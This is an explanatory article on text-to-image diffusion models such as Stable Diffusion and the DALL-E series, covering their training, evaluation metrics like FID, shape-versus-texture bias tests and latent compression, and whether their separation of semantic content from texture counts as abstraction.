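# Semantic and textural decomposition in image generators, and whether it amounts to abstraction

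## How image generators work and what is claimed about them

A text-to-image generator is a system of neural networks that turns a written description, the prompt, into a new picture. Developers train it on hundreds of millions of captioned images or more, and it can then depict scenes that appear in none of them. The best-known examples are OpenAI's DALL-E models and Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model.

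People who build and study image generators often describe them as handling semantic content and texture separately. Semantic content is which objects the image shows and how they are arranged. Texture is the surface appearance that local statistics can describe, such as the look of grass or fur. The essay *Generative modelling in latent space* gives the example of a dog in a field. Viewers rarely notice if the blades of grass change places, but they immediately notice a change of similar size in the dog's eyes. Some take the split as a first example of layers of abstraction inside a neural network, with a compact account of the scene in one place and the fine detail in another. Whether it counts as abstraction depends on which split one has in mind and how one defines abstraction.

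### One prompt, from text to picture

Stable Diffusion v1 is a convenient case because its developers published the design and the trained network. CompVis's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* uses the prompt "a photo of an astronaut riding a horse on mars".

A text encoder first breaks the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector, a list of numbers, for each. Stable Diffusion v1 uses the unchanged text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions.

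Stable Diffusion does most of its computation on a latent, an array of numbers that stands in for the image. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the latent is a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, so 16,384 numbers replace 786,432 colour values. The program starts by filling the grid with noise, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and different noise leads to a different picture.

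The next component is the denoising network, a U-Net, which shrinks its grid of activations in stages and then enlarges it again. It receives the noisy latent, the current noise level and the vectors for the prompt, and estimates which part of the latent is noise. A sampling routine removes some of the estimated noise and returns the result to the network for another round. CompVis used 50 rounds when evaluating the model. Dieleman, in *Perspectives on diffusion*, describes the process as repeated updates to a canvas that starts out full of noise.

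The prompt enters through cross-attention, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, added to the U-Net:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each position in the image grid produces a query (a row of $Q$), and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value (rows of $K$ and $V$). The product $QK^T$ scores how well each position matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the token values. A position where the horse is taking shape can therefore draw heavily on the token for "horse". The U-Net does this calculation at several depths in every round.

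When the last round is over, a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass.

### How the networks learn to do this

Training has two stages. In the first, developers train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that turns an image into a latent and a decoder that turns the latent back into an image. Several penalties push the reconstruction towards the original. One compares pixels, another compares the features that a pretrained network extracts from the two images, and a third comes from a network that learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. Rombach and colleagues call this stage perceptual compression because it discards detail that people do not notice. They leave semantic compression, which means learning how objects and layout are composed, to the diffusion model trained in the second stage.

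In the second stage the autoencoder stays fixed and the denoising network learns its task from examples of spoiled latents. The recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, who applied it directly to pixels. The spoiling follows one equation:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the clean image, or in latent diffusion the clean latent, and $\epsilon$ is random noise of the same shape, with mean zero and variance one. The index $t$ counts the noising steps, and $x_t$ is the mixture at step $t$. As $t$ grows, $a_t$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero, so the image fades and the noise grows. The designers fix $a_t$ before training. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps and increased $\beta_t$, the share of fresh noise added at each step, linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The value of $a_t$ is the product of the factors $1-\beta$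 up to step $t$. On that schedule, $a_t$ is about 0.08 at step 500 and about 0.00004 at step 1,000. For data with variance one, $a_t/(1-a_t)$ is the signal-to-noise ratio.

One training example goes as follows. The program picks a clean latent, a random step $t$ and a random $\epsilon$, mixes them by the equation, and gives the network $x_t$, $t$ and the caption. The network outputs its estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over many examples:

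$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\;\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\;\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network with adjustable parameters $\theta$, $c$ is the encoded caption, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. Ho and colleagues trained without captions, so their version lacks $c$. They started from a bound on the probability the model assigns to the training images. This bound gives each noise level its own weight, but they dropped the weights because doing so produced better pictures. The simpler loss puts less emphasis than the bound on steps with very little noise.

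An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean image, as Dieleman points out, because the noising equation can be solved for $x_0$:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

At every noise level, then, the network has an implicit best guess at the finished picture. Generation does not jump straight to that guess. In the sampler of Ho and colleagues, each round computes

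$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\right) + \sigma_t z$$

which removes a small part of the estimated noise and, except in the last round, adds a little fresh noise $z$ of size $\sigma_t$. Other samplers leave out the fresh noise or take longer strides, which is how Stable Diffusion manages with 50 rounds.

### The DALL-E models and latent diffusion

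The DALL-E name covers three different designs. The first, described by Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues (2021) in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation*, uses a transformer rather than diffusion. An autoencoder turns each image of 256 by 256 pixels into a grid of 32 by 32 tokens, each with 8,192 possible values, and a transformer with 12 billion parameters predicts caption and image tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words. DALL-E 2, described by Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, has a "prior" that produces a CLIP summary of the image from the caption and a diffusion "decoder" that renders it. The decoder works on pixels at 64 by 64, and two further diffusion models enlarge the result to 1,024 by 1,024. DALL-E 3 uses latent diffusion. Betker, Goh and colleagues report in *Improving Image Generation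 with Better Captions* that it works in the latent space of Rombach and colleagues' autoencoder, with a different text encoder (T5) and a second diffusion model in place of the usual decoder, which improved fine details such as lettering and faces. They trained it on 95% machine-written captions and published little else about its construction. OpenAI's later GPT-4o apparently went back to predicting images piece by piece, according to *Generative modelling in latent space*. Comparing a finding about DALL-E with one about Stable Diffusion therefore requires knowing which version of DALL-E was studied.

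### Visual encoders as measuring tools

To check whether two pictures show the same thing, researchers usually compare their outputs from a visual encoder, a network that summarises an image as one or more vectors and is trained separately from the generator. Many of these comparisons use CLIP or DINOv2.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying text. An image encoder and a text encoder each output a vector. For a batch of $N$ pairs (they used 32,768), the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, and training raises the $N$ similarities of true pairs while lowering the $N^2-N$ similarities of false ones. The image vector comes to record whatever helps to pick out the right caption. That information is enough for CLIP to match the accuracy of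 a standard classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without using any of the 1.28 million examples used to train that classifier.

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 without text on 142 million images by self-supervision, meaning that the images themselves supply the training signal. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of one picture, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's output. The student also receives the picture with some patches hidden and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. Oquab and colleagues avoided captions because they only approximate what is in an image, so an encoder trained on them may lose pixel-level detail. DINOv2 gives a vector for the whole picture and one for each patch, which makes it useful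 for questions about parts and positions.

Neither encoder was built to measure semantic content in the sense of objects and their arrangement. Ramesh and colleagues say that CLIP's summaries capture style as well as semantics, so a high CLIP similarity can partly reflect a shared style.

### FID and its main weakness

Most of the literature reports picture quality as the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. FID scores a whole set of generated images against a set of real ones. A program runs both sets, typically 50,000 images each, through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records 2,048 numbers per image from the layer just before the classification. It then fits a Gaussian (a multidimensional bell curve) to each set and computes the distance between the two:

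$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the real and the generated images. The matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features vary together, and $\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better. FID on a standard set of small photographs fell from 13.51 to 3.17 when Ho and colleagues switched to their simplified loss.

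FID's main weakness is that its features follow ImageNet's categories closely and can miss whatever does not help to tell those categories apart. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) showed this with generated faces in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. ImageNet has no category for a face or a person, and FID was most sensitive to things around the face, such as seat belts and bow ties. Without changing the generator, they then selected among its outputs so that Inception's top predicted classes came in the same proportions as for real photographs. FID dropped from 5.30 to 4.70, about 11%, but the same distance computed on CLIP features dropped by only 0.7%, so the faces had hardly improved. They also cite evidence that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture more than on shape, which makes FID poorly suited to settling disputes about content and texture.

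At low values, FID no longer tracks how real the images look to people. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for real ImageNet validation photographs measured against the training photographs. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or below, yet people can still tell their pictures from real ones. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 helps somewhat, but according to *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026), the score still compares only two fitted Gaussians and merges realism and variety into one number. A half-point gap between two good generators is little indication of which pictures look better, though a ten-point gap between two versions of one model is informative.

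### The argument from image generators to abstraction

The claim that image generators contain an example of abstraction can be set out in four steps:

1. Image generators handle semantic content and texture separately.
2. The separation is the model's own. Neither the designer nor the observer put it there.
3. The semantic part is an abstraction of the image.
4. Studying such splits can therefore reveal layers of abstraction in neural networks.

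Much of the language of semantics and abstraction comes from the people who build image generators. Ramesh and colleagues write that DALL-E 2 can vary a picture while keeping "both its semantics and style" and changing only "non-essential details". Rombach and colleagues write that imperceptible details "are abstracted away" in the latent space. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, a good latent should "make abstraction of texture" while preserving structure.

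The second step is meant to rule out two other explanations. A designer can create a split by building one network for content and another for rendering, and an observer can create one by measuring pictures with an encoder that already ignores texture. Either split would be real, but it would reveal little about what networks learn to do on their own. The third step depends on a definition of abstraction, and there are several exact ones. One is the natural latent, a variable that makes the parts of a system independent of one another and can be recovered when any one part is missing.

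The conclusion matters most to interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal activations. Nobody can follow billions of parameters one at a time, so these researchers would like to find levels at which a short description is accurate even though it leaves out the lower-level detail. Image generators are useful for this because a researcher can change something inside the network and see the effect in the picture.

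## What "semantic" and "textural" can mean

The claim that image generators handle semantic content and texture separately can be true in one sense and false in another, because researchers draw the line between the two in different places. Five distinctions share the same pair of words:

1. Noticeability sets the detail that people see against the detail they miss. Rombach and colleagues draw this line when they train an autoencoder to discard imperceptible detail. Where it falls depends on how closely someone looks.
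2. Spatial frequency sets broad areas of light and colour (low frequency) against changes over a few pixels (high frequency). Blurring a picture removes the high frequencies. Drawing this line takes only a formula and a cut-off, with no viewer, trained network or language involved.
3. A visual encoder such as CLIP or DINOv2 keeps some properties of a picture in its output and drops others. By this standard, two pictures have the same content if the encoder gives them nearly the same vector.
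4. Object kind and layout contrast with local surface statistics, such as how often stripes or speckles occur in a patch of skin. This is closest to the everyday meaning of the words.
5. A caption mentions some things and leaves out the rest. Text-to-image models depend on this line, because the prompt supplies what a caption would mention and the model has to fill in everything else.

The five often coincide. In the example of the dog in the field, the exact position of each blade of grass is textural under all five. In other cases they differ, and a result that holds for one may fail for another.

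### Texture as a table of correlations

*Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) gave texture an exact definition that much later work relies on. The definition starts from the idea that a texture is stationary, meaning its statistics are the same in every part of the picture. A description of a texture should therefore record which features occur, and which occur together, but ignore where.

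The features come from a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. Gatys and colleagues used VGG-19, a CNN trained to recognise objects. In each layer, every filter produces a map of how strongly it responds at each position. If $F_{ik}$ is the response of filter $i$ at position $k$, the layer's Gram matrix has one entry for each pair of filters:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_k F_{ik}F_{jk}$$

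The sum runs over all positions, so the result contains no record of position. An entry is large if two filters tend to respond strongly in the same places.

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for vertical edges and one for orange, and only four positions. The rows of $F$ are the filters and the columns are the positions:

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\1&0&3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G=FF^{T}=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&10\end{pmatrix}$$

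The top-left entry is $2^2+1^2=5$, the bottom-right entry is $1^2+3^2=10$, and the other two are $2\cdot1+1\cdot3=5$. Shuffling the columns corresponds to moving pieces of the picture around:

$$F'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&2&0\\0&3&1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G'=\begin{pmatrix}5&5\\5&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The Gram matrix is the same as before, so in this layer the two pictures have the same texture. The matrix does change if only the orange moves and no longer falls on the edges:

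$$F''=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1&0\\0&1&0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad G''=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

The picture has as much edge and as much orange as it had at first. The zeros record that the two no longer coincide.

Gatys and colleagues tested the definition by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the image's Gram matrices matched those of a source photograph. Matching only the lowest layer gave an image close to noise. The result was almost indistinguishable from a natural texture when they matched all layers up to the fourth of VGG-19's five pooling stages (the points at which the network shrinks its maps). When the source was a photograph of an ordinary object, the new image kept small regions of it intact but scrambled their arrangement, and the intact regions grew as more layers were matched. Texture in this sense can therefore include short contours and small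 parts of objects.

The method fails on very regular surfaces such as brick walls. *Non-Stationary Texture Synthesis by Adversarial Expansion* (2018) notes more generally that matching Gram matrices captures regularities and larger structures poorly.

A more serious problem with defining texture as what remains after content is removed is that texture statistics can retain nearly all the information about the kind of object in an image. Gatys and colleagues trained a linear classifier on only the Gram matrix of the last pooling stage. Although the Gram matrix discards layout, the classifier's top five guesses included the right category for 87.7% of ImageNet photographs, against 88.6% for the full network.

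The same three researchers used Gram matrices for style transfer in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* (2015). Their program searches for an image with the content of a photograph and the style of a painting. It matches the image's activations to the photograph's at each position, and the image's Gram matrices to the painting's. They call content and style separable because the program can vary one while holding the other roughly constant, but say the two "cannot be completely disentangled".

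### The cue-conflict test

The best-known test of whether a network classifies images by shape or by texture also uses style transfer to make its images. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, took a photograph of a cat and gave it the texture of elephant skin. People still see a cat, but ResNet-50, a standard CNN, gave its highest probability, 63.9%, to "Indian elephant".

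Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 images of this kind from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, in 16 everyday categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked a category. The score, shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while four CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. Its shape bias rose to 81%, so the preference for texture had come largely from the training data.

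The score has faults. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. They also found that style transfer lets shape leak into the texture cue, and that many of the images are hard to make out. When they asked people to name the texture and shape categories, agreement between participants was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

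In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time, rather than putting cues in conflict, and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept. ResNet-50 kept 80% when they smoothed away fine surface variation, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape, such as the contours of an object's parts.

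Burgert and colleagues disagree with Geirhos and colleagues partly over what counts as texture. The smoothing filter removes rapid, low-contrast variation but keeps strong edges, so coarse folds in an elephant's skin can remain. Shuffling pieces about 37 pixels wide breaks up any larger pattern. A Gram matrix would therefore record as texture many of the contours that Burgert and colleagues count as local shape.

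### Diffusion models as classifiers

A text-to-image model produces pictures, so it can take the cue-conflict test only if someone first turns it into a classifier. Clark and Jaini described a way to do this in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023). A program adds noise to the test image and runs the model once for each category, with a prompt that names the category. The prompt that leads to the closest reconstruction decides the answer:

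$$\hat{y}=\arg\min_{y}\;\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[\,w_t\,\lVert x-\hat{x}_\theta(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the test image or its latent, $\hat{x}_\theta$ is the model's prediction of $x$ given the prompt for category $y$, and $w_t$ is the weight for noise level $t$.

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, ran the test on three generators. Imagen, a Google diffusion model that works on pixels, had a shape bias of 99%. Stable Diffusion had 93%, and Parti, a token predictor like the first DALL-E, had 92%. Individual people scored between 92% and 99%, and the best earlier network, a very large classifier trained on four billion images, scored 87%.

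Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion noise contributes to shape bias. Noise obscures fine detail before coarse shape, so a network trained on noisy images may rely more on shape. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on images with diffusion-style noise, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its accuracy across 17 sets of unusual images fell from 56% to 43%. Noise probably isn't the whole explanation, because Parti had a shape bias of 92% without diffusion training.

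*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) found a simpler cause for Imagen's result. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the test images from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64 to fit Imagen's input, which removes high frequencies before the model processes them. When Wolff and colleagues shrank the images the same way, enlarged them again and gave them to a version of CLIP, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91%. A slight blur raised the shape bias to 96%, the human average, while the model's accuracy on the wider benchmark fell from 78% to 72%.

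But shrinking cannot explain the results for the other two generators, because Stable Diffusion received the images at 512 by 512 and Parti at 256 by 256, both larger than the originals.

The training objective also seems to matter. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained one network design on the same data while varying the balance between classifying images and modelling which images are likely. Shape bias rose steadily as they gave more weight to modelling, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixed models. They argue that a classifier can succeed with local texture alone, whereas a model of whole images also has to get the overall structure right. Their networks were not diffusion models, but the comparison rules out architecture, data and input size as explanations for the difference.

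A model with a high shape bias may still base its decisions on the background rather than the object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) reports that diffusion classifiers depend heavily on the background and lose far more accuracy than a CLIP-type model on a test designed to expose this. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, found the opposite when they trained diffusion classifiers from scratch. On a set of bird photographs in which the background usually gives away the type of bird, their classifier reached 79.4% on the hardest group of images, compared with 32.2% for a standard classifier. Both results may hold, since the first concerns classifiers made from text-to-image models and the second, models trained for one narrow task.

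The cue-conflict results are indirect evidence for the claim about generators. They show that several generators give more weight to shape than to texture when the two disagree, but a network could do this and still mix shape and texture in every layer.

The test also applies to visual encoders. Jaini and colleagues measured a shape bias of 80% for CLIP with one prompt per category and 57% with an average over 80 prompts, although the image encoder was the same. According to *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024), further training on ImageNet shifts CLIP's bias from shape towards texture, and training at higher resolution shifts it further. Two studies that define content as "what CLIP keeps" may therefore use different standards.

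### Four hard cases

The quickest way to see how the five distinctions differ is to make one change to a picture and classify that change under each distinction.

Giving a horse a zebra's stripes leaves its outline and pose almost the same. The stripes are a repeating surface pattern that a Gram matrix describes well, but they also change the kind of animal, and any caption would mention the zebra. The everyday contrast between object kind and surface statistics fails here because the surface statistics determine the kind. Frequency doesn't settle whether the stripes are semantic or textural either, since they are broad bands if the animal fills the frame and fine detail if it is far away.

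A brick wall that fills the frame has no object in front of it and hardly any layout beyond the repeating bricks. By the stationary definition, the whole picture is texture, and Geirhos and colleagues treat a photograph of many bottles side by side the same way. But a caption would mention "a brick wall". Replacing the brick with plaster changes what the caption has to describe, even though it changes only the surface statistics.

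Small printed lettering has the reverse problem. Changing one word on a medicine label alters a few thin strokes and barely changes the label's statistics. The meaning depends on how the strokes are arranged, so the change belongs with layout, even though it is high in frequency. Someone checking the dose would notice the change at once, but an encoder that shrinks its input to 224 by 224 pixels may receive no legible letters, and most captions would leave the word out.

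Blurring a face removes high-frequency detail. Everyone notices the blur, but the picture still shows a face in the same place. The blur that Wolff and colleagues used lowered their CLIP model's accuracy on everyday objects by only six points, so a mild blur may have little effect on such an encoder's output. A strong enough blur hides who the person is, so a caption that names them no longer fits.

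The table gives the side on which each change falls.

| Change | Noticeability | Spatial frequency | Visual encoder | Kind and layout or surface statistics | Caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A horse gains a zebra's stripes | Semantic | Depends on distance | Semantic | Both | Semantic |
| A brick wall becomes plaster | Semantic | Both (mortar lines are coarse, grain is fine) | Semantic | Textural | Semantic |
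| One word changes in small print | Depends on the reader | Textural | Textural if shrinking erases the letters | Semantic | Usually textural |
| A sharp face becomes mildly blurred | Semantic | Textural | Mostly textural | Textural | Textural unless it mentions the blur |

### One latent, two names

The same ambiguity has led researchers to describe one autoencoder's latent in opposite terms. Rombach and colleagues, who introduced the autoencoder, write that working on its latent lets a generative model focus on the "important, semantic bits of the data". Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Semantics Lead the Way*, call it the texture latent. They take their semantic latent from a separately trained visual encoder. Their generator, Semantic-First Diffusion, denoises the semantic latent ahead of the texture latent.

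Both names make sense because each group compares the latent with something different. Rombach and colleagues compare it with the pixels, and they separate image detail by whether a viewer would notice it. Once most of the invisible detail is gone, objects and layout make up a larger share of what is left.

Pan and colleagues compare an autoencoder's latent with the output of a visual encoder. A latent made for reconstruction has to preserve the look of fur and grass, which a visual encoder can largely discard. The visual encoder also makes the kind of object easy to identify from its output, which the autoencoder's training does not require. By this standard, the autoencoder's latent is the textural one.

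The "texture latent" holds more than texture. Pan and colleagues' system discards the semantic latent at the end and decodes the picture from the texture latent alone, so if the picture shows a dog, the texture latent must contain the dog, including where it stands. The texture latent is also a grid with a value at every position, whereas texture in Gatys and colleagues' sense has no positions.

*Generative Latent Video Compression* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds a third usage. It calls the latent of a video autoencoder a "semantic latent space" and ties semantic information to squared error, the average squared difference between the pixels of two images. Most of the variation in natural images is at low frequencies, so squared error mainly reflects coarse structure, and this usage is close to the frequency distinction. The paper also counts motion as semantic, because squared error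 rises sharply when something is out of place. If this criterion is applied strictly, rearranging the blades in a high-contrast patch of grass would count as a semantic change, even though few viewers would notice it and no caption would mention it.

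## Compression that removes detail the eye does not notice

A digital photograph contains far more information than people notice. Latent diffusion models use an autoencoder to discard much of the unnoticed detail. The case for this design is based on a measurement that Ho and colleagues made on a diffusion model that worked directly on pixels.

### Rate and distortion

Compressing a picture involves a trade-off between rate and distortion. The rate is the number of bits needed to describe the picture, and the distortion is how much the decompressed picture differs from the original, by a chosen measure. Using more bits lowers the distortion, and a rate-distortion curve plots the two against each other. Dividing the rate by the number of colour values in the picture gives bits per dimension, which allows comparisons between pictures of different sizes. An uncompressed photograph uses 8 bits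 per dimension because each colour value is a whole number from 0 to 255.

A diffusion model can serve as a compression method if the sender and the receiver both have a copy. The sender starts with the noisiest version of the picture, which costs almost nothing because the receiver already expects pure noise. Slightly cleaner versions follow, one for each denoising step. At every step the receiver's network predicts the next version, and the sender pays only for what the network could not predict. Ho and colleagues add up the cost as follows:

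$$L=\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x_T|x_0)\,\|\,p(x_T)\big)+\sum_{t=2}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)}_{\text{rate}}\;\underbrace{-\log p_\theta(x_0|x_1)}_{\text{distortion}}\Big]$$

The sender has the original $x_0$ and so knows the distribution $q$, while the receiver has only the prediction $p$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$ is roughly the number of bits the sender needs to send the receiver a sample from $q$. The last term is the number of bits needed to correct whatever error remains at the end, and Ho and colleagues count it as distortion. The whole sum is the bound from which they derived their training loss.

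They measured the bits needed to compress images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values each. The table shows how the bits add up over the 1,000 denoising steps, and how far the network's estimate of the picture is from the original at each point.

| Steps completed | Bits per dimension so far | Bits for the whole picture | Root mean squared error (0 to 255) |
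|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.007 | 22 | 38.0 |
| 800 | 0.054 | 166 | 18.5 |
| 900 | 0.120 | 368 | 12.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.776 | 5,455 | 0.95 |

The last 100 steps account for 93% of the rate. Removing the final error of 0.95, about one brightness level in 255, takes another 1.97 bits per dimension and brings the total to 3.75. More than half of the full code therefore describes differences that nobody can see.

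Ho and colleagues go further and say that most of the rate also describes imperceptible detail, but the evidence for this is weaker. They measured the error in pixel values without asking anyone to look at the pictures, and an error of 12 levels can be visible on a smooth surface. The curve also has no break where invisible detail ends and visible content begins.

The code was only a thought experiment in 2020, because nobody had a practical way to send the noisy samples for a large picture. *Lossy Compression with Gaussian Diffusion* (Theis, Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) built a proof of concept for pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. It outperformed HiFiC, then the leading compression method based on a generative model. *Lossy Compression with Pretrained Diffusion Models* (2025) extended the approach to Stable Diffusion.

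### Two stages and four losses

Rombach and colleagues used measurements by Ho and colleagues to argue for splitting image generation into two stages. When a diffusion model is trained on pixels, its loss can put little emphasis on invisible detail by giving low weight to the steps with very little noise. But the network still has to process every pixel at every step, in both training and generation. Rombach and colleagues therefore moved perceptual compression into an autoencoder, which they train once and can reuse for many generators.

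The training loss of the autoencoder is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pixel}} + L_{\text{perceptual}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta\,L_{\text{reg}}$$

The pixel loss alone produces blurry pictures, as Dieleman notes in *Generative modelling in latent space*, because squared error mainly reflects coarse structure. When an autoencoder is trained only on this loss, recording grass as more than a green area barely reduces the error.

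The perceptual loss restores some of that incentive. It compares a pretrained network's activations $\psi_l$ for the original $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, with a weight $w_l$ for each layer $l$:

$$L_{\text{perceptual}}=\sum_l w_l\,\lVert\psi_l(x)-\psi_l(\hat{x})\rVert^2$$

These activations respond strongly to edges and surface patterns, so a blurred lawn now counts as a large error.

The adversarial loss comes from the network that learns to tell reconstructions from real pictures. It rewards a patch for looking real, even if it doesn't match the original, so a patch of grass can score well with every blade in the wrong place.

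The regularising loss keeps the latent's values in a moderate range, which makes them easier for the diffusion model to learn. Rombach and colleagues use two versions. In the first, the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each latent value, and the loss is the KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. At full strength, this loss would severely limit how much information the latent can hold, but they give it a weight of about one millionth. Dieleman argues that at this weight it does little more than control the scale of the values and suppress outliers. The second version replaces each vector in the latent with the nearest entry in a learned list called the codebook.

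Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained several autoencoders on ImageNet, then trained a generator on the latents of each (*Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders*). They report pixel accuracy as the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is $20\log_{10}(255/e)$ for a root mean squared error of $e$ levels, so higher is better.

| Autoencoder | PSNR | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated pictures |
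|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel loss only | 32.18 | 6.21 | 12.92 |
| Pixel loss and strong regularisation | 29.40 | 17.41 | 34.60 |
| Stable Diffusion type, with all four losses | 29.85 | 1.89 | 6.49 |

The autoencoder with only the pixel loss reproduces the pixels most accurately, but the one with all four losses has much better FID scores for its reconstructions and for the pictures generated from its latents. So while Ho and colleagues used "imperceptible" to mean a small error in pixel values, in latent diffusion it also covers large pixel errors, provided that two neural networks score the result well.

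### How far to shrink the picture

The downsampling factor $f$ says how many times narrower and shorter the latent grid is than the picture. Stable Diffusion v1 has $f=8$ and $c=4$ numbers at each position, so a picture of 512 by 512 pixels shrinks by a factor of 48:

$$\frac{512\times512\times3}{64\times64\times4}=\frac{786{,}432}{16{,}384}=48,\qquad\text{or in general}\qquad\frac{3f^2}{c}$$

Each position in the latent covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels and replaces the block's 192 colour values with four numbers. That is 48 times fewer values, but the saving in storage is smaller because a latent value usually takes more than the 8 bits used for a colour value. At 16 bits per latent value, the latent is 24 times smaller than the uncompressed picture.

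To find a good factor, Rombach and colleagues trained six diffusion models on ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, with $f$ set to 1 (working directly on pixels), 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Each model had about 390 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps on a single graphics processor. After training, the factor 8 model's FID was 38 points lower than the pixel model's. The models with factors 1 and 2 improved slowly. At factor 32, quality stopped improving after comparatively few steps because the autoencoder had already discarded too much. Factors from 4 to 16 gave the best balance between training speed and image quality.

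The gap of 38 points measures how efficiently the models learn with a fixed amount of computing power. Pixels take up so much memory that the pixel model could process only 7 pictures per step, compared with 64 for the model with factor 8. Over the whole run, it trained on about 14 million pictures, compared with 128 million for the other model. The experiment shows that learning from pixels takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how good the pixel model would have become with nine times the computing power.

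The poor result at factor 32 also depends on how many numbers the latent keeps at each position. Rombach and colleagues list reconstruction scores for a whole range of autoencoders, including these with the KL loss:

| Downsampling factor | Numbers per position | Overall reduction | FID of reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 4 | 48 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 16 | 48 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 64 | 48 | 2.04 |
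| 32 | 16 | 192 | 7.3 |

At the same overall reduction, factors 8 and 16 score almost the same and factor 32 is only slightly worse. By contrast, an autoencoder with factor 32 and a codebook of 16,384 entries scored 31.83. According to *Generative modelling in latent space*, some newer autoencoders use factors of 32 or even 64 and compensate by storing more numbers per position.

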